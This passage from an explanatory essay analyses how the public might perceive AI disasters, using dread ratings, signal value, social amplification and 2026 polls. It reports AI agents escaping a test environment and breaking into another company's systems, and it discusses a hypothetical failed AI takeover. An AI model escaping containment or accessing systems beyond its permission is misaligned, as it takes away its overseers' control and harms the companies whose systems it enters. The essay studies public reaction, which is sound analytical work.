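| It could have killed huge numbers | Catastrophe 4 → 6, dread 4.5 → 5.5, severity 3.5 → 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The AI attack still scores as extreme if only one of the guesses about choice, newness, gut-level dread or control is wrong by the amount shown. The guess for gut-level dread has the least evidence behind it, but it would have to fall from 5.5 to about 3.4, far below the rating for surgery, to bring the score under 2.5 on its own.

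However, the ratings are unlikely to change one at a time. In the 2013 data, hazards that people considered more controllable were usually also less dreaded. If the public came to believe that an AI attack came from a bug in a familiar product that customers had set up carelessly, all four ratings could change together and, with the same number of deaths, lower the dread score to 1.7, well short of extreme.

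The score would also depend on how people died. An attack that disabled hospital equipment or emergency calls might kill several hundred people over several months, in different towns and with a separate explanation for each death. Spreading the deaths out lowers the score to 2.3. People might not realise until long afterwards that the deaths were part of one event.

Misuse is slightly more likely than an AI attack to lose its extreme rating, because it starts with a lower score and already resembles crime. It would probably still rate as extreme if attackers used AI to do something criminals had never managed before, such as spreading a new disease. If they used AI only to plan a conventional shooting, people would have much less reason to put the attack in a different category from other shootings.

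The failed takeover has the least certain score, because people could reasonably base its catastrophe rating on either the few who died or the number who might have died had the operators been slower. Using the second number raises the score from 1.7 to 2.9, level with nuclear power.

Public views of nuclear power suggest that many people would judge a failed AI takeover by what might have happened. Slovic and colleagues note that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, and that experts expected few if any later cancer deaths. In 2013, Americans still gave nuclear power some of the highest ratings on the list for catastrophe and severity. Engineers can describe a reactor's potential to kill, but after a failed takeover the public would have to imagine what the AI system would have done next. Some people might decide instead that the shutdown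 proved the safeguards worked.

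## Why can an event that kills few people alarm a whole society?

An event that kills few people can alarm a whole society if people take it as a warning that similar or worse events may follow. Risk researchers call the strength of this warning the event's signal value. Signal value matters for AI because a failed takeover might kill hardly anyone and still make people afraid of the next attempt. A mild trial of this idea came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents escaped from a test and entered another company's systems. Polls show at most a small change in Americans' overall opinion of AI afterwards, and it's hard to say what caused any change because so much else was in the news.

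### Why death tolls aren't enough

Anyone comparing safety measures needs some way to say how bad an accident would be for society. The simplest way is to count the deaths and perhaps give large disasters extra weight. In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff examined proposals that did this with a formula:

I = N^α

Here I is the social impact of one accident, N is the number of people it kills, and α is a constant that sets how heavily large accidents count. The impact of several accidents is the sum of their separate impacts. The table compares one accident that kills 100 people with 100 accidents that kill one person each.

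| α | One accident, 100 deaths | 100 accidents, one death each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |

Most proposals set α above 1, because many people think one large disaster is worse than many small accidents with the same total death toll. Setting α at 2 makes the single disaster 100 times worse.

No positive value of α can make the formula work for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor. The accident killed nobody at the time, so N and the impact are both 0. Giving nuclear power its own multiplier wouldn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero. If the radiation eventually caused one fatal cancer, the impact would be 1, and any train crash with two deaths would count as worse.

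According to *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), the Three Mile Island accident devastated the company that owned the plant. It also led to stricter regulation, more public opposition and less use of reactors around the world, and it may have made people more worried about chemical plants and genetic engineering. The accident probably didn't cause all of this, since opposition was already delaying American reactors before 1979. But even a small part of these effects is more than the formula predicts.

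### Accidents as warnings

Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff recommended abandoning formulas based only on the number of deaths. They argued that an accident with little direct harm can have immense consequences if it makes people think future accidents are more likely or more serious. Analysts should therefore work out in detail what an accident would lead to.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose people think a reactor disaster would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, an average of one death a year. If a near miss convinces them that the chance is 1 in 1,000, the average rises to ten. The near miss killed nobody, but people now expect an average of nine more deaths a year for as long as the reactors run. A train crash that kills 50 people may hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk, because everyone already knew that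 trains sometimes crash.

People don't usually do this calculation, but in one small study their reactions followed the same pattern. Slovic's group asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some, such as a bus skidding off an icy road, revealed little about the hazard, while others suggested a problem with a safety system. The women's ratings of grief and suffering followed the number of deaths. How worried they would be, and how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat, depended more on how much they could learn about the hazard from the accident. The study had few participants, and the researchers wrote the accidents to differ in this way, so it shows only that people can separate the two reactions.

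In *Perception of risk*, Slovic plotted how strongly people thought an accident with each of 30 hazards would warn society of similar or more destructive accidents. This signal value tended to be highest for hazards that were high on both dread and unknown risk. People would take a nuclear reactor accident as a strong warning but learn almost nothing new from a bicycle accident.

AI probably falls close to the part of the risk map where people treat accidents as warnings of worse to come. Generative AI had by far the highest unknown score in the Italian survey of digital hazards, and an AI attack that killed many people would probably score about as high on dread as nuclear power. If so, people could see even a fairly harmless accident in which an AI system escaped control as a strong warning.

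However, people can interpret the same event differently. An engineer could find Three Mile Island reassuring because the containment building held in most of the radioactive material, while someone living nearby might conclude that the operators didn't know what was happening inside the reactor. Signal value depends on which interpretation spreads, and researchers can't predict that from hazard ratings alone.

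### From the event to the ripples

Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues developed the idea of social amplification to explain how such interpretations spread. Media, institutions and groups can enlarge the public response to an event or shrink it. In the 1980s, for example, Americans showed little concern about radon gas in their homes or driving without seat belts, although both were well-documented dangers.

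The process begins with an event, such as an accident, a routine leak, the discovery of old pollution or a report of people's exposure to a chemical. Somebody decides what to measure and announce, and this choice can shape the reaction before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was worried about contaminated food and water, so the agency concentrated on those, although it knew that leaded petrol was also an important source of exposure. People therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water from the start, but not about the risk from the air.

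Information then travels through the news media and through conversations among friends, neighbours and colleagues. Kasperson and colleagues identify four features of it that can enlarge the reaction:

- **Volume.** Repeated stories keep attention on a hazard and remind people of earlier accidents, even if the coverage is balanced.
- **Dispute.** When experts argue in public, people may doubt that anyone understands the hazard.
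- **Drama.** During the Three Mile Island accident, the public heard that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days.
- **Symbols.** Nuclear energy may make people think of mushroom clouds, and solar power of warmth and comfort.

An equal amount of reassurance may not cancel out frightening news. The physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them.

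As the information spreads, individuals and groups interpret it and pass on their own version. Kasperson and colleagues call them amplification stations, and they include scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and people whose friends value their opinions. Each station ignores some of what it receives, draws conclusions from the rest and connects those conclusions to its values. People are also more likely to believe an independent scientist than a press release from the nuclear industry. Groups of friends tend to share an outlook, so different groups can reach opposite conclusions about the same event and then resist information that contradicts their own.

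People and institutions then respond. They rely on mental shortcuts and on the views of their group, and a hazard that becomes an issue in an election campaign can divide the public further. They may also start to avoid a place or technology because of its bad name, as happened with Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump. Signal value belongs to this stage as well. Kasperson and colleagues list events that could be strong signals even though none of them has to involve a death:

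| Event | What people may conclude |
|---|---|
| Scientists report that CFC gases are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared |
| Regulators or company officials resign for reasons of conscience | Those in charge are hiding the risks |
| Chemicals spread beyond a hazardous waste site | Those in charge have lost control |
| Scientists dispute whether a health study is valid | The experts don't understand the hazard |
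| Regulators call a contaminant in drinking water a very low risk compared with others | Those in charge don't care about the people it will harm |

The contaminant in the last row shows how an attempt to calm people can alarm them, even if the regulators' comparison is accurate.

Finally, the responses have further effects, which Kasperson and colleagues compare to ripples from a stone dropped in a pond. These effects reach the victims first, then the company or agency responsible, then the rest of the industry and sometimes other technologies. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first welcomed the news, but worldwide sales of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

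Some of an event's wider effects can increase the physical danger. After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, even though these are the riskiest parts of running a reactor.

### Can the framework predict anything?

The main criticism of social amplification is that it describes reactions better than it predicts them. If a small accident causes panic, a researcher can point to dramatic headlines and call the reaction amplification, but if the public ignores a similar accident, the researcher can say that people weakened the signal. Because the framework fits both outcomes, neither can count as evidence against it.

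It's also unclear what baseline researchers should compare a society's reaction with when judging whether the society has amplified a risk. Kasperson and colleagues usually start from the experts' technical estimate of the harm. Yet they also insist that there is no "true" risk for society to distort, because people's responses are part of what makes a risk large or small.

They anticipated much of the criticism about prediction. They called their proposal a "fledgling" framework rather than a complete theory, and wrote that its ability to predict public reactions "must await the test of time". It was meant to bring together explanations that psychologists, anthropologists and political scientists had treated as rivals, so that other researchers could test how those explanations fit together.

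This is a reasonable defence of a first paper, but it doesn't help forecasters much. The framework lists many things that could affect the reaction to an AI attack, including the amount of coverage and the credibility of the company. It doesn't include estimates of how much each one matters, or of which matters more when they have opposite effects. To test it properly, researchers would have to write down their predictions before they saw the reaction.

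### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Other developers, including Anthropic, disclosed similar cases. The OpenAI incident was a testing accident rather than an AI attack, and nobody died, so any large public reaction would have had to come mainly from its signal value.

In theory, the signal was strong. The technology was new, few people understood it, and its makers had failed to contain it. By 28 July the story also had a frightening label. The OECD's database of AI incidents has an entry from that date, with a summary written by AI, titled *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*. More details came out in August. In September a researcher at Anthropic quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and resignation for reasons of conscience is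 one of the events on Kasperson and colleagues' list.

If signal value works as the theory suggests, opinion of AI should have become more negative. Two pollsters each repeated a question about AI that year, and their results don't agree. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reported that 39 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos in September that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53 percent said in September that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March.

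The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could easily be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll was equally precise, the margin of error for the change between the two polls is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, which is more than the 3-point rise. The August poll is also a poor baseline because it came after the first reports in July, so some people may already have reacted.

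Quinnipiac's March poll is a better baseline because it ended four months before those reports. But six months is a long gap, and the incident could have made people more negative while something else, such as growing use of AI, made them more positive. The two figures show only that there was no large net change.

### Other polls from 2026

Most of the other polls that year asked their question only once, either before or after the news. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) lists the dates of five surveys with randomly recruited samples. Two of them, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), took place before the first reports. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the results of a third, which ABC News ran with The Washington Post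 and Ipsos in October. The table combines Roser's five surveys with the later Quinnipiac poll and the two from Reuters/Ipsos.

| Dates in 2026 | Poll | Negative answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19–23 March | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% |
| 4–11 May | Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 39% |
| 22–28 June | Pew | More concerned than excited | 52% |
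| 16 June–19 July | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the US over ten years | 39% |
| August | Reuters/Ipsos | Negative impact on society | 36% |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos | Negative impact on society | 39% |
| Released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% |
| 9–13 October | ABC/Post/Ipsos | Bad for society | 57% |

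The sharp rise in the last row, three weeks after another Ipsos poll found 39 percent, may be because more people picked a side. In the October poll nearly everyone chose either good or bad, whereas half of the respondents to the September poll weren't sure or didn't answer. Roser notes that many people take a middle answer when they can. In Pew's survey, 37 percent did.

Opinion had also been moving before the incident. Gallup found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in May 2026, returning to about its 2023 level. Annenberg's negative figure fell slightly, from 42 percent in February and March to 39 percent in June and July. Fear of extinction can also rise without a famous incident. YouGov (2025) found that concern about AI ending the human race grew from 37 to 43 percent between March and June 2025. A 3-point change in the summer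 of 2026 is small compared with the Gallup and YouGov increases.

Some of the later results look like reactions to the incident. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65 percent for AI eliminating many jobs and 33 percent for AI causing human extinction. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. We can't tell whether these fears were new without answers to the same questions from before July. The hacking question also didn't distinguish between AI acting alone and criminals using it. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in October, but a Pew Research Center (2026) report published in June had already found majorities saying AI was advancing too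 quickly.

### What else was in the news?

By the time of the September polls, people had much more to react to than the incident. Major AI companies were calling for a slowdown in development, and 69 percent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Data centres were annoying nearby residents, and candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections. President Trump, who had called the warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology leaders at the White House at the end of the month.

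In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September poll to that week's warnings about AI. In the United States, YouGov reported rapidly rising concern in a poll from 18 to 21 September. This timing fits a reaction to the warnings better than a delayed reaction to the July incident. But the incident may have partly prompted the warnings. If so, the two should not be treated as separate causes, because amplification works through such indirect effects.

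The incident could also have affected something that these questions don't measure. People's views on whether AI does more harm than good in daily life depend on jobs, schools and privacy as well as on rogue agents. People may believe in a danger without giving it much priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll from about two months before the news. In that poll, 27 percent of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A strong signal might raise the share who give AI priority without changing the share who think extinction is likely.

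These explanations are plausible, but they all came after the results. If opinion had changed sharply, the same theory would have explained that too. The results from the summer of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against the claim that a strong signal is enough to alarm a whole society, and they don't settle much else. A better test would have been to ask the same people before and after the incident whether they feared losing control of AI, and then compare those who had heard about it with those who hadn't.

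### Turning a story into a warning

Many people may not have heard about the Hugging Face incident. That summer, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, to find messages that would persuade people to support rules for AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants in August had not heard about the incident beforehand.

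Engagious held its first round on 28 and 29 July. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophic risk seem believable. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced them with a simple account of the incident. The change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Many participants were horrified, and dangers that had seemed speculative in July now seemed real.

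The story made a future disaster easier to believe in even though the incident had done little damage, which is what we would expect from an event with signal value. This also suggests that an example can persuade people who don't trust the experts giving the warning.

The evidence is weak, however. Engagious also changed other parts of the script, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may be partly why participants brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. News about AI between the rounds could also have changed opinion. Engagious was looking for the most persuasive message, and people who hear a prepared story in a focus group may react more strongly than people who see a headline while doing something else.

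The focus groups and the national polls are still compatible. The incident may have frightened people who heard a clear account of it but barely affected the national averages, because so few had heard one. Almost everyone would hear about a destructive AI attack within hours, so the weak national reaction in 2026 is a poor guide to how people would react to an attack with many victims.

### Rogue AI or a careless company?

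People who had heard about the incident still had to decide what danger it signalled. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, not going rogue. In her account, OpenAI built agents that could attack computer systems, set them an impossible task and put them in a badly secured environment without monitoring them. She thinks talk of rogue or scheming machines lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful.

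The interviewer also quoted a much more alarming view from Ajeya Cotra, who helped write a report on the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Khlaaf replied that METR didn't have the system logs and had read too much into the agents' messages, since agents trained to cooperate, and perhaps on old hackers' forums, might write like conspirators without having any intentions.

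Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to be careful about what the agents wanted, or whether they wanted anything, but it is less convincing as a reason for the public to stay calm. Khlaaf herself compares AI to nuclear power, noting that Chernobyl got out of control without being intelligent. If a leading AI company neglects basic precautions, similar accidents could happen again, and more capable agents could do more damage. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, the event would be a warning that those in charge have lost control of the hazard.

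Other parts of her argument do weaken the signal. She says the incident cost millions of dollars in computing, so only a few organisations could repeat it, and that ordinary precautions would easily have caught it. She also says cybersecurity experts were among the least alarmed.

Many Americans were probably ready to believe that the company was careless. Gallup found in May that only 27 percent trusted businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly. In September, 74 percent told the Quinnipiac University Poll they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Lange reported that 73 percent worried the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. People who distrust the companies can still fear the machines, and a company's denial that its system had gone rogue might convince very few of them.

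After an AI attack, the same argument would probably begin within hours, before investigators knew much. If most people took the attack as a sign that one company had been careless, they might mainly fear that company. If they decided that nobody can reliably control such systems, their fear could spread to every company that builds them, much as people who distrusted one Swiss cheese came to distrust its French rivals.

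## Why does dread outweigh the odds, and would that be a mistake?

People often judge a danger by how it makes them feel, and feelings respond more to how bad an outcome would be than to how likely it is. This is one reason a rare disaster can frighten people more than a common hazard that kills many more. Letting dread outweigh the odds is sometimes a mistake, but not always, because death counts leave out things people reasonably care about. Whether it is a mistake is harder than usual to judge for AI, because experts disagree widely about how large the danger is.

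### Judging risk by feeling

Affect is the quick good or bad feeling that something evokes. Someone who uses the affect heuristic relies on this feeling, instead of weighing the evidence, to answer a difficult question such as how risky nuclear power is.

Psychologists proposed the heuristic to explain why, in many surveys, hazards that seem riskier also seem less beneficial. Risky activities should generally be useful ones, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless. The 2013 survey of 30 hazards found no link between perceived risk and lower perceived benefit. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic reported in 1994 that the pattern depended on how people felt about an activity. People tended to judge the risks of an activity they liked as low and its benefits as high, and did the opposite for one they disliked.

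*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this explanation. In the first, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had to give each rating within 5.2 seconds. If people rely more on their feelings when they have little time to think, time pressure should strengthen the link between high perceived risk and low perceived benefit.

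Time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit. The average correlation between different people's risk and benefit ratings of the same item was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. But people under time pressure answered only about a second faster per item, so they didn't have much less time to think. When the researchers instead correlated each person's ratings across the items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

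The second experiment is more informative. Just over 200 students in Oregon rated three technologies, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. One passage described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a 10-point scale, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

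Many students didn't react this way. Only half of the passages changed the rating they were meant to change. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 percent of the time and in the opposite direction 23 percent.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. They confirmed the main result, except that reading about a technology's low benefits did not make it seem riskier. They also pointed out that neither study shows feelings cause the link. A person who reads that nuclear plants are safe could reason, without emotion, that safe plants have fewer expensive shutdowns and are therefore more useful.

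Attitudes to AI follow the same pattern. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,100 people surveyed in Germany with 119 academic AI experts. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit in it (a correlation of −0.64), and this link was weaker among the experts (−0.30). After an AI attack, many people might therefore see AI as less useful for medicine or schoolwork, even though the attack was no evidence about either.

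### Why fear neglects probability

In 2001, the economist George Loewenstein and his colleagues developed a broader account called "risk as feelings". They distinguished the emotions people expect to have if something goes wrong from the fear or dread they have now, while thinking about it. Expected emotions fit easily into a calculation, because a person can ask how bad the regret would be and how likely it is. Present fear fits less easily, because it can come from a vivid mental picture, and a picture of a plane crash looks the same whether the chance of a crash is one in a thousand or one in ten million.

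*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) contrasts these fast, instinctive reactions with "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and scientific evidence. The two can conflict in the same person, as when a nervous flyer knows the accident statistics but still grips the armrest.

Physical anxiety seems to respond only weakly to probability. In a 1972 experiment, people waiting for a possible electric shock were about as anxious when the chance was 5 percent as when it was 50 percent.

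In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some participants to imagine an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and others to imagine one with some chance of losing $20. The table shows the typical amount people said they would pay to avoid the shock or the loss.

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
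| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

To avoid losing the money, people offered 18 times as much when the odds were 99 times as high, so they took the odds into account, though not in full proportion. To avoid the shock, they offered $10 when the chance was 99 percent and $7 when it was 1 percent. A proportional offer for the 1 percent chance would have been about 10 cents, and $7 is 70 times that.

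People react to how bad an outcome is but give little weight to how likely it is, a tendency the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. His evidence in *Probability Neglect* (2002) includes an experiment on arsenic in drinking water. When the description of the resulting cancer was vivid, people would typically pay no more to remove a risk that was ten times larger. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) applies the idea to terrorists, who can cause far more fear than the likely harm would justify.

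The evidence for probability neglect is weaker than its fame suggests. The shock payments were hypothetical. Rottenstreich and Hsee also reported that uncertainty makes emotionally attractive prizes, such as a kiss from a film star, more appealing relative to cash. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that a large 2018 replication of this choice found a very small effect in the opposite direction. The replication did not test the shock payments, so it does not contradict the result about fear, but it weakens the general theory that any strong emotion makes people insensitive to odds.

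An AI attack would leave people with vivid images, such as footage of the victims. If officials then announced that another attack had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in the next year, the number might do little to reassure people who had seen that footage, even if it were true and precise.

### Does the dread scale measure emotion?

A high dread score may mostly reflect how much harm people think a hazard would do, though many researchers take it as a sign of strong emotion. Gut-level dread, for instance, made up only about a quarter of nuclear power's 2013 score.

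*Judging dread*, a doctoral thesis (Griffiths, 2015), tested whether the dread score measures emotion. Of its 1,838 participants from 28 countries, some answered an emotionally worded questionnaire and others a neutral one. If the score measures emotion, the emotional wording should have raised it generally. Instead, the wording mainly changed ratings of personal control and voluntary choice. It barely changed ratings of how severe the consequences would be, which had a much larger influence on how people judged a hazard's consequences.

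Griffiths concluded that the dread factor is primarily an unemotional measure of severity, and that emotion belongs to a separate factor connected with control and choice. This fits the Basel study's finding that a word's emotional tone helps predict perceived risk even after accounting for the nine standard ratings.

However, changing the wording of a questionnaire is a mild way to stir emotion. People may already feel so strongly about a hazard like nuclear war that loaded words add nothing. Emotion could also have shaped their idea of a disaster's severity long before they saw the questionnaire. Gut-level dread and severity are so closely correlated across hazards that averages can't easily separate them.

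An extreme dread score in a survey taken after an AI attack would show that people considered such attacks deadly, catastrophic and hard to escape. It wouldn't by itself show that they were panicking or had ignored the odds. Researchers would need to measure fear and estimates of probability separately.

### The case against dread

Sunstein thinks dread often leads people into error. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, he argues that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy will follow statistical evidence rather than their judgments. Feelings may help someone jump out of the way of a car, but they are a poor way to compare two hazards that kill at very different rates.

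The argument holds even if deaths aren't all that matters. Suppose someone has good reason to consider death in a terrorist attack three times as bad as death in a road accident. That person should still worry less about terrorism if it is a thousand times less likely to kill them. A bad outcome deserves extra weight, but that weight should shrink as the outcome becomes less likely, and with probability neglect it hardly does.

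Fear that ignores the odds also makes people easy to manipulate. Anyone who wants to frighten the public, whether a terrorist, a campaigner or a company selling protection, needs only to describe a terrible outcome that is possible. Money that a government spends on an unlikely disaster is also not available for ordinary hazards that kill people every day. Which policies frightened people favour is a separate question, but Sunstein argues that the fear itself is a bad guide to policy.

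### What death counts leave out

Slovic argued in 1987 that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk. Laypeople may lack information about hazards, but their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and includes legitimate concerns that experts tend to omit.

Two hazards can each kill ten people a year and still deserve different treatment. A government might reasonably leave skiing alone if the people who die knew the danger and enjoyed the sport. But if a factory kills neighbors who get nothing from it, their deaths involve an injustice. People who call the factory riskier may understand that the death tolls are equal and be counting the injustice as part of the risk.

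A steady loss and a rare catastrophe can also have the same average toll. Ten deaths every year and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of 10,000 deaths both average ten deaths a year. But the catastrophe could overwhelm hospitals, destroy a town and leave nobody to rebuild it. A society can insure itself against steady losses much more easily than against its own collapse.

Slovic's defence is strongest when the odds are uncertain. Road deaths hardly change from year to year, so statisticians can estimate next year's total quite accurately. Nobody has a comparable record for a new technology. Someone who fears it more than the official estimate justifies may be allowing for the chance that the estimate is wrong, which is reasonable when the experts are guessing.

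None of this excuses probability neglect. A concern for fairness explains why an involuntary risk should count for more, but not why people should value avoiding a 1 percent chance of a shock nearly as much as avoiding a 99 percent chance. Sunstein and Slovic are partly talking about different things, since people can be right about which outcomes are worst and still give far too little attention to how likely they are.

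### Are sudden deaths worse than slow ones?

In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) argue that sudden mass deaths, which they call "dread risks" following Gigerenzer, actually harm a population more than the same number of deaths spread over time.

They illustrate the argument with a population of 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At every step, each young adult has one child, everyone moves up one age group, and the oldest group dies. In one version of the story, five young adults die at once. In the other, one young adult dies at each of five steps. Working through the example gives these population sizes:

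| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five die at once | 35 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| One dies at each step | 39 | 37 | 35 | 33 | 31 | 30 |

Both populations end at 30, because the children the victims never had can't have children either, but the first gets there sooner. The gaps between the rows add up to 4 + 7 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 20, the extra people-years the population loses when the deaths come all at once.

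Bodemer and colleagues got the same result with the 2010 population of the United States. They simulated an event that killed a fifth of one age group, either immediately or over ten years. Immediate deaths caused a greater loss of people-years whichever age group was affected, and the loss was greatest when the victims were children or young adults.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sudden deaths also happen earlier, on average, than the gradual ones. People who die earlier lose more years of life, and so do the children they never have. Much of the difference therefore comes from when people die rather than from their dying together. A disaster at the end of the ten years could easily have looked less harmful than the gradual deaths before it.

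The simulated disasters are also enormous, since a fifth of an American age group is millions of people. An AI attack that killed several hundred people would have no noticeable effect on the country's population, so this argument can justify extra dread only if people reasonably expect something far larger to follow.

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, criticise the simulations for a different reason. Natural selection acts on genes, they point out, and counting people-years ignores which genes survive. They offer a model in which a gene affects how its carriers respond to risk. Some deaths strike carriers independently, while a catastrophe kills a proportion p of all of them together. The catastrophe's death rate then counts for more in evolution, by a factor of

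α = −ln(1 − p) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a catastrophe kills 60 percent of carriers, α is about 1.5, so each death in it counts as one and a half ordinary deaths. This is because populations grow by multiplication. A group that loses 60 percent of its members has to grow to two and a half times its remaining size to recover.

In the model, natural selection can even favour the more dangerous choice. Suppose people can travel alone by car or together in a single plane that is four times safer. The gene that spreads most successfully makes three quarters of its carriers fly and the rest drive, so one crash can't kill them all.

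This may explain why people evolved to dread mass death, if early humans lived in small groups of relatives, but it doesn't justify the dread today. For several hundred deaths in a country of over 300 million, p is about one in a million and α is almost exactly 1. McNamara and colleagues say that avoiding planes makes no evolutionary sense now unless a large share of someone's close relatives are on board.

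The size of a person's social circle may also affect dread. *The Risks We Dread*, by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, suggests that people are especially sensitive to events that could kill as many people as they know personally. Bodemer and colleagues report that fear in that research peaked at around 100 deaths and rose no further for larger numbers. If this holds for AI, an attack that killed several hundred people could frighten the public about as much as one that killed several thousand.

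### Deaths in a disastrous year

Nuclear power is the usual example of public fear that exceeds the official risk. Almost 40 percent of the laypeople in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths from it if the next year were disastrous, while the official worst case was 3,300 prompt deaths.

The comparison is less damning than it looks. The official figure covers only prompt deaths, while some participants may also have been thinking of later cancers. The figure was also calculated rather than drawn from accident records. Slovic and colleagues acknowledged that estimates of how many people nuclear power could kill relied on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood.

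The size of the disaster isn't the main disagreement, because the average number of deaths stays tiny even if the disaster is much larger. At the official odds of about two million to one against in any year, an accident that kills 3,300 people gives an average of 3,300 / 2,000,000 = 0.00165 deaths a year, or about one every 600 years. At the same odds, the average would be one death every 200 years if the accident killed 10,000 people, and one every 20 years if it killed 100,000.

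So laypeople who considered nuclear power the riskiest item on the list can't have reached that view just by imagining a larger accident. They must have doubted the official odds, ignored them, or counted something other than deaths. Doubting an engineer's estimate of two million to one may be sensible, but it isn't sensible to treat those odds the same as a thousand to one.

### Do AI experts think the public is too afraid?

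AI seems at first to fit the nuclear pattern. On Brauner and colleagues' scale from −100 to +100, academic experts rated the risk in the 71 statements at 19.3 on average, compared with 34.7 for the public. The experts also saw more benefit (15.3 against −5.2) and gave risk less weight. Their overall judgment of AI fell by about 0.2 points for each one-point rise in perceived risk, while the public's fell by about 0.36.

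The difference was large for some of the most frightening statements:

| In ten years' time | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −46.7 | −11.6 | 23.3 | 39.3 |
| AI can recreate itself | 12.0 | 21.2 | 60.0 | 51.8 |
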